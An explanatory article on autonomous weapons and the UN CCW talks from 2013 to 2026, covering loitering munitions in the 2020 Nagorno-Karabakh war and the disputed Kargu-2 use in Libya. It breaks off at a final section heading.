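# Autonomous weapons in war while the UN talks on limiting them continued, 2013–2026

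## What autonomous weapons are and how the UN talks ran

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. States have discussed limits on such weapons since 2013 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have not agreed on any binding rules specific to them. Over the same years, there were reports of weapons with growing autonomy in wars in Nagorno-Karabakh, Libya, Ukraine and Gaza.

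In the meantime, these weapons are covered by international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out. The dispute is over whether those general duties are enough for a weapon whose user may not know what it will hit or when.

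### What makes a weapon autonomous

An attack has at least three steps: finding a possible target, selecting it, and applying force. Many ordinary weapons automate the first step or parts of the last. An autonomous weapon also selects the target itself and then attacks it. The term does not depend on a weapon's shape, and many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator makes every decision about targets and force.

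Military writers distinguish between weapons with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. Suppose a drone carrying a small missile circles over a road ten kilometres behind a front line, and its software classes a vehicle on camera as an army truck. With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture to an operator and fires only if she presses a button. With a human on the loop, a ten-second countdown appears on her screen and the drone fires unless she calls off the strike, even if she is looking at a different screen or the radio link has dropped. With a human out of the loop, nobody is watching. An officer launched the drone an hour earlier to attack army trucks inside a five-kilometre square, and he will learn what it struck only afterwards, or possibly never.

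On a plain reading of the ICRC's definition, the countdown version is already an autonomous weapon, because the strike needs no human act after activation. The veto is a safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on how much the operator can see and how long she has. Human control is the degree to which a person understands, limits and can stop a weapon's use of force. People can exercise some of it before launch, as the officer who launched the unwatched drone did when he chose the area, the hour and the kind of target. An operator who approves every picture within a second or two has very little control, even if the procedure looks strict.

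States disagree on how much human control to require and on what to call it. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on the 2021 talks, Bruun records that delegations argued over whether complying with humanitarian law requires human "control", "judgement" or "involvement". Most wanted "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who opposed it, and the term was not adopted. The wording matters in cases like the strike on the truck, where the officer was plainly involved but may not have controlled it an hour after launch.

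The dispute over vocabulary reflected a disagreement about what humanitarian law requires. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC held that the law calls for value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might improve compliance. Neither claim fits every weapon equally well, because judging whether a wounded soldier is trying to surrender is a different task from recognising a missile by its speed.

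The missile case also shows that autonomy does not require artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, an automatic air-defence gun in service on warships since 1980, follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. Its radar detects an incoming object, and its computer works out from the object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then fires at a threat without waiting for a sailor to approve each burst, which would take too long. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) lists air-defence and anti-missile systems among autonomous weapons, along with tanks and submarines.

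AI makes it harder for users to foresee what a weapon will do. The crew of a gun that fires at anything above a certain speed on a certain course can say in advance what will set it off. Users of a program that has learned to recognise trucks from thousands of pictures cannot list everything it will treat as a truck, and it may miss one under a tarpaulin or mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper for the 2026 conference, raises particular concern about non-deterministic AI, which can give different outputs for the same input.

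### The convention, consensus and the two tiers

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its rules on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 states parties, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final document adopted at the latest conference. A Geneva treaty on autonomous weapons would most likely be another such protocol.

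The precedent campaigners cite most readily is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before the weapons were widely used. The ICRC wants the same for autonomous weapons. But the ICRC's own paper describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and spreading fast, which weakens the comparison. States could conceivably still ban some kinds before they come into general use, though ship-defence guns have been in general use for several decades.

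CCW states decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state party objects. The Associated Press reports in the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* that any single country can block an agreement, and that any deal is likely to be limited to what every country will accept. The experts who draft a text adopt their report by consensus, and the states parties then decide by consensus what to do with it. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions cannot create a CCW protocol.

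Supporters of the consensus rule value it because it keeps the states that build the weapons in the talks, and a protocol without those states would leave their weapons unrestricted. In September 2026 Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for the issue, and Britain and China also backed continued work there, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting. Keeping these states involved is a real argument for consensus, but the rule also lets the states with most to lose from a strict text block it.

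The most widely discussed design for new rules is the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC's version would prohibit weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the geographic scope, duration, situations and scale of use. The ICRC says expressly that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. Its rules would allow a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, with restrictions, but prohibit a device that fires at whoever walks past. Whether they would allow the officer's truck-hunting drone would depend on how predictable its software was and whether the limits on area and time were tight enough.

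The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, because soldiers may be wounded, sick or surrendering when the weapon reaches them. For objects, the ICRC wants to confine such weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops. It may carry troops in the morning and civilians by the afternoon, and a weapon launched in the morning has no reliable way to detect the change.

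In 2021, France and Germany proposed a different dividing line, between fully and partially autonomous weapons, and a ban on the fully autonomous ones. Bruun reports that several delegations doubted that anyone could regulate by levels of autonomy. Their doubt seems well founded, because the same drone can run with or without the countdown, and an inspector looking at the hardware would see no difference.

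### From the 2013 mandate to the 2026 elements

In November 2013 the CCW's states parties agreed on a mandate to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. From 2014 to 2016, delegations exchanged views with lawyers, engineers and campaigners at informal meetings of experts. At the Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, the parties replaced these meetings with a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group has met since 2017 and is open to every state party. Its first task was to explore and agree on possible recommendations on options. In 2019 the parties widened the task to considering, clarifying and possibly developing the legal and operational framework.

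The talks produced eleven nonbinding guiding principles the same year, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that humans, not machines, remain responsible for their use, and that compliance requires human–machine interaction of various types and degrees. The principles do not specify which type of interaction a given weapon needs, or how much.

The group tried and failed to fill that gap in 2021, when it met for 20 days, more than in any earlier year. Delegations disagreed about the meaning of autonomy, human control, and whether the word "lethal" belonged in the subject. India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping the word, while most others pointed out that a weapon can break the law without killing anyone. The Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021 (United Nations, *Final document of the 6th Review Conference*, 2022), ended without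 a mandate to negotiate, and the expert group carried on.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific instruction. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The elements would be building blocks for a text, and the phrase "without prejudging its nature" let a state work on them without conceding that they would end up in a treaty. The group would meet for ten days a year and finish preferably before the end of 2025, but it needed until September 2026. Meanwhile, three regional groups could not find anyone to chair the convention's 2025 annual meeting, and the parties cut it to a single day.

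Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, based its work on a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round. After 30 days of formal meetings, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms the date. This was the first time all the participating states had accepted one detailed text on the subject.

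It starts by describing the weapon. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, the elements cover a weapon combined with technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without intervention by an operator, and that can cause death. They leave out cases in which the people who plan or carry out the attack determine the specific target and the timing. That excludes a drone that waits for approval of each strike and, it seems, one whose operator marks a particular vehicle and leaves only the last stretch of flight to software. The elements do cover the unwatched drone. The countdown version is open to argument, because a state could claim that an operator who lets the clock run out has chosen both the target and the moment.

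The elements also set out what states should do to comply with humanitarian law. States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of human command, set suitable limits on the types of target and on the operation's scale, duration and area, and make it possible, as far as feasible, to stop or disable the weapon. They should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine. When presenting the report, in den Bosch also pointed to measures across a weapon's life cycle, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects.

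In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria's delegate found its ambition "quite below our expectations" and complained of late deletions by a few delegations. The elements are a clear advance on 2019 in detail, especially on limits of time, place and target, but they are thin as the first half of a two-tier treaty. In August the ICRC had called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected that it did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or restrict targets to objects that are military by nature. After the adoption, the ICRC judged that the group had confirmed general principles of existing law without agreeing on specific prohibitions or restrictions. It added that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not in the final text.

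### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its planned close into the early hours of 21 November. It endorsed the elements and decided how the work should continue, as the expert group had asked.

The new mandate directs the group to write the instrument itself, rather than assemble elements of one as it did under the 2023 mandate. The group must still work by consensus and without prejudging the instrument's nature. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*. Some accounts, including ABC Color's, overstated the outcome by describing it as the opening of formal negotiations.

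日本時事新聞 reports that, under the final document, the instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and ways of putting them into practice. The group will consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing, which could lead to new prohibitions. Thöni told reporters that the process should work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate. This is broadly the two-tier approach, but it was his own interpretation and delegations don't have to share it.

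The group will meet for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the annual meeting of states parties in November 2027, and the group will submit its report to the 2028 meeting.

One of two open questions is the legal nature of the instrument. The group's report must recommend what nature and form it should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Before the conference, the United States had argued for a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, while seven states, including Austria and Panama, wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year. The conference adopted neither position. States could use a non-binding text to guide military manuals and procurement without waiting for ratification, but a government that ignored it would breach no new obligation.

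It is also unclear what will happen in 2028. The group can recommend a protocol only if none of its members objects, and the states parties can act on the recommendation only if none of them objects. As reported, the mandate ends when the group delivers its report, and it does not commit states to adopt the instrument or begin negotiations afterwards. A single state could keep the recommendation vague, or accept a clear one and then block it at the meeting of the parties. The Eighth Review Conference is not due until 2031.

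The conference also missed a 2026 deadline set by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, whichever of two accounts of it is right. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, said after the conference that he had wanted a legally binding instrument negotiated and concluded by the end of the year, as Anews reports, while the Associated Press describes a deadline for launching negotiations. Nakamitsu works for Guterres, so her account deserves more weight. By the summer, Guterres was asking for less. In a joint appeal of 25 August, he and the president of the ICRC asked states to use the November conference to move to negotiations, and the ICRC's working paper of that month put the negotiations in 2027. When the conference opened, Guterres again urged delegates towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", in a video message quoted in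 Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026).

Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. She said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She was disappointed that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and said states had missed an opportunity, though it saw the overwhelming number of countries in favour of negotiating as a strong signal.

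Nakamitsu compared the mandate with more than a decade in which states had never agreed to draft an instrument of any kind, and by that standard she is right that the talks moved forward in November. The ICRC compared it with the spread of the weapons, and by that standard two more years of drafting with no promise of a binding text is little progress. The ICRC's comparison is more useful for anyone who wants limits in place before the weapons are common.

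## Loitering munitions and the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020

A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys it by crashing into it. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan used several Israeli models against Armenian forces in a war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both sides claimed. Writers on the subject often class these munitions as autonomous weapons. Some models select their own targets, but most fly with an operator who watches a video feed and approves the strike, so the use of loitering munitions in 2020 does not by itself show that any of them chose their own targets.

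### From launch to strike

To use a loitering munition, the crew enters a route and a search area, then launches it from a canister on a truck or ship or, with the smallest models, from a tube that one soldier can carry. An autopilot flies the munition to the area, where it circles. Its sensors may be ordinary cameras, infrared cameras or radio receivers. According to Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?*, software on some models compares sensor data with stored profiles of tanks, radars or people. Once the operator or the software has selected a target, the munition tracks it, dives and explodes.

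A person can intervene at several points. Before launch, the crew sets the area and, on models that recognise targets, the kind of target. During the flight, an operator with a radio link can redirect the munition, pick out a target on the video or approve one that the software proposes. On many models, the operator can also call off the dive if a civilian walks into view. An enemy who jams the radio link prevents every intervention after launch. Observers told Scientific American that the main advantage of autonomous munitions over remotely controlled drones is that they keep working when the link fails.

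Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, place the weapon between a missile and a drone. A homing missile has little time or space to search, so whoever fires it usually knows what it will hit. The crew of a loitering munition may know only that they are looking for tanks in a certain area over the next hour or two. A large armed drone fires missiles and flies home, while a loitering munition is destroyed in its attack. Some versions of the American Reaper drone cost about $32 million, and each Hellfire missile it carries costs about $140,000. Bode and Watts think a Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, probably costs around $50,000. At that price, an army can give infantry platoons their own air support.

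### The Harpy and the Harop

The Harpy, one of the oldest loitering munitions, is also among the most autonomous. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s to destroy air-defence radars that an army knew were in an area but could not locate exactly, because their crews might move them. It weighs 114 kg, can fly for nine hours and carries a radio receiver but no camera. Its operators give it an area and a set of radar frequencies. When the receiver picks up a matching signal, the Harpy homes in on the source and destroys it without anyone's approval. If the radar's crew switches the radar off in time, the Harpy breaks off its attack and resumes circling.

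The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, because the people who launch it decide to destroy any enemy radar in an area and its software selects which one. IAI advertises it as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon", according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023). ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, groups Harpy-type munitions with the Phalanx gun as weapons that armed forces have fielded for decades. China, India, South Korea and Turkey bought the Harpy. China had it by 2002, eleven years before the CCW mandate, so a ban on this kind of weapon could not have been pre-emptive.

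IAI developed a radio link for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that operators could designate targets remotely. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any army has used the weapon in its autonomous mode.

The Harpy is one of the easier autonomous weapons to justify because it attacks only radars. Zak Kallenborn, a security analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Scientific American that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in his backpack. He considers weapons that rely on a camera much more prone to error. An air-defence radar also meets one of the conditions the ICRC wants to set for autonomous weapons, that their targets be military by nature. But the Harpy cannot see what surrounds the radar. If the defenders have parked the radar beside a block of flats, only the crew can take that into account, and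 they have to do it before launch.

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. It is slightly heavier than the Harpy, has the same range of 200 km and uses similar launch canisters. The main changes are the cameras and the two-way radio link. According to IAI, the Harop flies itself to a holding area and waits. The operator then directs it towards a target, selects the target on the video and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target and dives, but the operator can abort and try again with the same aircraft.

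The Harop's cameras brought a person back into the decision to attack and widened the range of targets. A Harpy can attack only things that emit a radar signal, whereas a Harop's operator can attack a truck, a gun or a group of soldiers.

Analysts disagree about whether the Harop can also attack without an operator. Some say it homes in on radars by itself, as the Harpy does, but Watts and Bode list only cameras among its sensors. In 2019 IAI unveiled the Mini Harpy, which can reportedly either attack a radar with no operator involved or use its camera and wait for an operator's approval. Lucy Suchman, a sociologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that systems that can be switched between such modes are not good enough, because requiring a person to disable an autonomous function is not meaningful control.

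### The Bode and Watts study

Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from manufacturers in ten countries to see where the design of these weapons was heading. They chose models from established producers, including eight from Israel and four from the United States, as well as from newer producers such as Turkey, Poland and China. They also chose models that had been used in combat and several that never entered service, such as Britain's Fire Shadow, because cancelled projects are also evidence of what designers were trying to build. They left out weapons used by armed groups, and also Iranian models, partly because little is known about their automation. Their information came from sales brochures, defence ministries, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media.

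The early models were designed to attack radars. Since about 2010, manufacturers have turned to smaller munitions for infantry and special forces. Of the 24 models, 14 had what Bode and Watts call anti-personnel target profiles, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

The 14 models with an "anti-personnel target profile" are those that can carry a fragmentation warhead, which scatters metal to kill or wound soldiers. The term does not mean that they have software that recognises people. The 14 include the Israeli Hero-120, which its manufacturer sells mainly for destroying tanks. The figure of 18 comes from companies' advertising, and some of those models have never been used in a war. The 24 models were chosen deliberately, so 14 out of 24 is not an estimate of the share among all loitering munitions.

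Even so, the targets of loitering munitions have shifted from radars towards people. UVision, an Israeli company, advertises its small Hero-30 as "ideal for anti-personnel missions". This shift makes the ICRC's objection to autonomous weapons that target people more pressing.

Bode and Watts also argue that long range and endurance make these weapons less predictable, because anything within range that matches the target profile could become a target. This seems overstated for a munition with an operator. Its range is how far a crew can send it, and the area it searches may be far smaller. Their point about endurance is stronger, because a crew that launches a munition with nine hours of fuel cannot know what will be next to the target when it dives, and can find out only if someone keeps watching.

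The number of countries making loitering munitions more than doubled between 2017 and mid-2022. Dan Gettinger, a drone researcher cited by Bode and Watts, estimated that it rose from 10 to almost 24. In a summary of their study for an ICRC blog, Bode and Watts put the 2017 number at "less than 10". The number today is probably higher, since the later estimate dates from the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

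The study's most important finding for the UN talks concerns latent autonomy, a technical ability to attack without an operator's approval that is built in or easily added but said not to be used. All 24 models appear to have some automatic navigation, and many can track a moving target once an operator has marked it. At least eight also have software that recognises targets, according to manufacturers or other sources. If a model has all three functions, a software update could remove the need for the operator's approval.

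Manufacturers of loitering munitions differ in how they talk about autonomy. The Australian company DefendTex, which makes the Drone40, says its systems will never attack without a person's authorisation. The chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

The evidence for latent autonomy is weaker than such remarks suggest, because much of it comes from companies that benefit from making their products sound advanced. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Bode and Watts quote, says the autonomy described in brochures often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that an operator has identified. Elbit Systems, another Israeli manufacturer, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". Bode and Watts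 found references to AI in only two of the 24 models, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. They say they cannot know whether anyone uses the latent functions, and write in their summary that loitering munitions "appear not to be currently used" as autonomous weapons.

A state that says its operators approve every strike cannot easily prove it. Kallenborn told Scientific American that letting the weapon make that decision could be as simple as changing a couple of lines of code, and that a state could hide the change from inspectors.

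An operator's approval may also be a weaker check in combat than in advertisements, which tend to show a calm operator at a tidy desk. Bode and Watts point out that a soldier who launches a small munition from his backpack is close to the fighting and under stress, and may accept whatever target the software proposes. For such a weapon, the difference between latent and actual autonomy could be very small.

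### Azerbaijan's campaign

Azerbaijan had used the Harop before 2020. In April 2016, during brief fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said a Harop had struck a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven of them. Azerbaijan reportedly also sent Harops against artillery and air defences. Bode and Watts suspect that this was the first use of a loitering munition in combat.

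*Time* magazine later raised the possibility that the seven volunteers were the first people killed by a "killer robot". Bode and Watts reply that this is difficult to assess without details of the strike. If the crew flew the Harop in its usual way, a human operator saw the bus on a screen and decided, rightly or wrongly, that it was a military target.

The war lasted from September to November 2020. Bode and Watts link three Israeli-designed loitering munitions to Azerbaijan's campaign, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

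| Munition | Weight | Range | Endurance | Evidence of use in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | 135 kg | 200 km | 9 hours | Praise from an Azerbaijani official; reports and footage of strikes on air defences |
| Orbiter 1K | 13 kg | 100 km | 2.5 hours | Footage of one that crashed or that the defenders disabled; reports of a strike on an artillery position |
| SkyStriker | 35 kg | 100 km | 1–2 hours | Unconfirmed reports of use; three captured after crashing |

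IAI designed the Harop to destroy air defences, and news reports credit it with destroying Armenian ones, including Russian-made S-300 missile systems. Hikmet Hajiyev, a foreign policy adviser to Azerbaijan's government, called it "very effective". He had an interest in saying so, but he also confirmed that Azerbaijan had used it.

The Orbiter 1K is a much smaller weapon, which its manufacturer markets for attacks on people and unarmoured vehicles. Azerbaijan could produce it domestically. The Israeli company Aeronautics had set up a joint venture there in 2009, and in 2016 the two sides extended their agreement to cover production of the Orbiter 1K.

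The SkyStriker's record is the hardest to establish. Oryx, an open-source project that documents military losses, counted three that were captured after crashing. This is good evidence that Azerbaijan flew the SkyStriker, but it does not show that any hit a target. The claim that Azerbaijan used it extensively against moving vehicles appeared in an Indian news report about India's own order for the weapon, which is not the most independent source.

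Journalists called the conflict a "drone war", a label that covers both loitering munitions and remotely piloted drones. A photograph of a burnt-out missile launcher shows that the launcher was destroyed, but usually not which aircraft destroyed it or who chose it as a target. Even a carefully checked count of destroyed vehicles therefore cannot show how much of the damage autonomous weapons did. The fighting also reached towns, and Bode and Watts are uncertain whether Azerbaijan used loitering munitions there.

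### Who chose the targets

The case for calling loitering munitions autonomous weapons rests mostly on what they could do. Bode, Huelss and colleagues write in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that armed forces reportedly use a growing number of systems that "could qualify" as autonomous, such as loitering munitions. An essay on the website E-International Relations goes further, describing AI-driven autonomy as already a reality of warfare and citing "the Israeli Harop/Harpy" as an example.

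The Harpy selects a target radar without an operator, while the Harop normally has one. Watts and Bode list Azerbaijan as a user of the Harop but not of the Harpy. Press coverage has added to confusion between the two weapons because the Harop is sometimes called the "Harpy 2", a name used in at least one report of an attack on an S-300 in 2020.

In the available descriptions of the three loitering munitions used in the war, a human operator controls what each one attacks. The Harop's operator selects the target on video. An official at Elbit said that attacking with a SkyStriker was "really just dragging an icon on the screen", and the company says the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. The Orbiter 1K's operator either flies it or watches its camera feed, although a 2015 report said it could scan an area, find a target and destroy it independently.

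These accounts come mainly from the manufacturers and describe how the weapons are supposed to work, not what Azerbaijani crews did. Bode and Watts see possible signs that all three munitions could attack without a person's assessment, and they consider the exact quality of human control in the war uncertain. But they too describe the munitions as operating in practice with a human in the loop.

On this evidence, operators used loitering munitions effectively in the war, but it is not established that any of the weapons operated autonomously, since having that capability does not prove that anyone used it. A treaty based on the expert group's 2026 elements would probably not have covered a typical Harop strike, because the operator chooses the target and when to strike.

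Better evidence could change this conclusion. Kallenborn suggests that inspectors could examine the code in weapons that an enemy has shot down or captured. The software in one of the captured SkyStrikers might show whether it could select a target by itself. An investigator would also need a record of the crew's settings to find out whether it ever did.

The manufacturers' descriptions and the phrase "human in the loop" do not indicate how good the operators' control was. Both apply to an operator who chooses a target by dragging an icon onto a vehicle and to one who first studies the vehicle for five minutes to see who gets in.

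### Orders after the war

Several orders followed within about a year. In February 2021 news emerged that an unnamed Asian country was buying a naval version of the Harop. In September 2021 Indian media reported that India's army had ordered more than 100 SkyStrikers, which a company in Bengaluru would make in a joint venture with Elbit. Later that year Israeli newspapers reported that Morocco was paying $22 million, reportedly for loitering munitions. Watts and Bode list Morocco as a buyer of the Harop.

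Countries that bought loitering munitions after the war had reasons unrelated to it. Indian reports linked the SkyStriker order to tension on the country's borders with China and Pakistan, and in July 2020, two months before the war, an Indian magazine explained why the army wanted a small Israeli loitering munition. Israel's army had acquired a new model for urban combat that May. The number of producing countries had been growing since at least 2017, and Bode and Watts cite the fighting in Ukraine to explain the forecast growth of the market.

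The war probably helped the sellers, since a combat record is a strong selling point. When Russia's KUB munition was cleared for export, its manufacturer advertised its "successful experience of combat use". Azerbaijan's campaign let Israeli companies make a similar claim in a market that was already growing.

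## The Kargu-2 in Libya and the dispute over what it did

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish four-rotor loitering munition that one soldier can carry. In the first half of 2020, forces allied with Libya's internationally recognised government reportedly used it against troops retreating from Tripoli. UN experts later classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon system, and many writers have since cited the fighting as the first attack on people by a weapon that selected them itself. The experts did not make that claim, and no published evidence appears to settle the matter.

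### What the Panel of Experts wrote

The UN Security Council set up the Panel of Experts on Libya in 2011 to monitor its sanctions, including an arms embargo. The panel's six members delivered their *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) in March of that year. Most of its 548 pages cover arms shipments, oil smuggling, frozen assets and abuses. The paragraphs on the Kargu-2 are in a short account of how breaches of the embargo changed the course of the war.

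At the end of 2019 the Tripoli government and Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east, were at a stalemate around the capital. Haftar held the access routes to the city and had the stronger air force. Turkey then sent the government warships, air-defence missiles, drones and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive, and its troops broke out of the city with support from Turkish howitzers and rocket launchers.

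According to paragraph 63 of the Panel's report, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" then hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel names the Kargu-2 as an example of these systems and mentions other loitering munitions as well. The Panel says the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it calls "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

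The Panel thus asserts that the munitions were set up to attack without needing a radio link, though they may still have had one. It does not describe any strike made without a link, and it does not say that a Kargu-2 killed or wounded anyone. The "or" in its first sentence leaves unclear whether a given convoy was the target of a Kargu-2 or of a Bayraktar TB2, a larger drone with a remote pilot.

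The Panel's sentence about programming can be read in more than one way. An operator might mark a truck on the video feed and leave the munition to finish its dive if the link fails. Or the operator might enter an area and a type of target and leave the software to select a truck or a person by itself. Only the second kind of weapon clearly meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The word "find" suggests that the Panel meant this kind, but the Panel does not explain.

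These paragraphs mention casualties only once, and that mention has caused some confusion. In the Panel's text, "suffered significant casualties" refers to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar. James Vincent, a journalist at The Verge, instead wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the attacks. Rešlová reprints his article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website.

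The usual date of March 2020 is also doubtful. The Panel places the attacks after an offensive that began only on 27 March, and gives no day or place for them. By its account, the government regained the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June. In its list of embargo breaches, the Panel says it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May. The munition may have arrived earlier, but April or May fits the evidence at least as well as March.

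The same list includes an Israeli Harpy, identified on 6 April, but names no country as responsible for the transfer. The Harpy attacks radars without an operator's approval, and the Panel credits the autonomous weapons and the larger drones with defeating the Pantsirs, which use radar. The Panel's remark about programming covers "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in general, so it may fit the Harpy better than the Kargu-2.

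The Panel's sources do not resolve this. A footnote to the whole account lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and commentary on social media. The Panel's rules forbid it to use social media as evidence without corroboration. But the footnote does not link any source to the sentence on programming, which could be based on the word of an officer who saw the munition's settings or on the manufacturer's advertising.

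The Panel gave much more detail about an attack on Tripoli's military academy in January 2020 than about the Kargu-2. An annex on the academy attack reproduces a technical report by the Tripoli government's military engineers, who identified a Chinese-made missile from its fragments and listed the dead. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. The difference makes sense because, to establish a breach of the embargo, the Panel needed to know whether Turkey had sent the munition to Libya, which it found Turkey had, and not how the munition selected its targets.

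### STM's advertising and the denials

STM, a Turkish state-owned company, presented the Kargu-2 at an arms fair in 2017. Army Recognition (2017) reported that it weighed 6.2 kg, had a range of 5 km, could fly for ten minutes and flew missions "in autonomous or manual modes". If the version in Libya was similar, its crew must have been within a few kilometres of the targets in either mode. Civilians also have much less time to wander into the area during a ten-minute flight than during the Harpy's nine-hour flight.

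The advertising covered more than navigation. Product text in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) describes image processing and machine learning for use against targets such as "vehicle, person etc.", and advertises an "autonomous and precise hit". In November 2020, after the fighting and before the UN report, sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) still listed both modes. Neither text explains what the operator must do in autonomous mode. Arms makers use "autonomous" loosely, as Elbit did for its SkyStriker, but an "autonomous and precise hit" is hard to read as a claim about navigation alone.

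After the UN report made headlines, STM denied that the drone attacked by itself. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. Trade press coverage, such as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, presented this as a denial that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously at all.

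İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But he said that Turkish forces attack only targets they have identified with complete certainty, and that a person also controls the flight to the target.

STM also changed how it described the weapon. Its brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, apparently from August 2021, uses the word "autonomous" only for navigation and describes the strike as "fully performed by the operator". That fits Güleryüz's account, though "fully autonomous navigation" is hard to reconcile with Demir's claim that a person controls the flight. The company may have been correcting careless advertising, or it may have stopped advertising a function that had become embarrassing. In either case, the brochure doesn't establish which software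 the munitions in Libya carried in 2020.

The denials deserve some weight because STM knows its product better than any outside commentator. But both STM and Turkey had reasons to play down what had happened, since STM wanted to sell the drone and Turkey was accused of breaking an embargo. Demir's assurance also concerned the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, but the Panel lists the Kargu-2 among transfers to the Tripoli government's forces and does not say who launched it.

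### Why nobody could establish the mode

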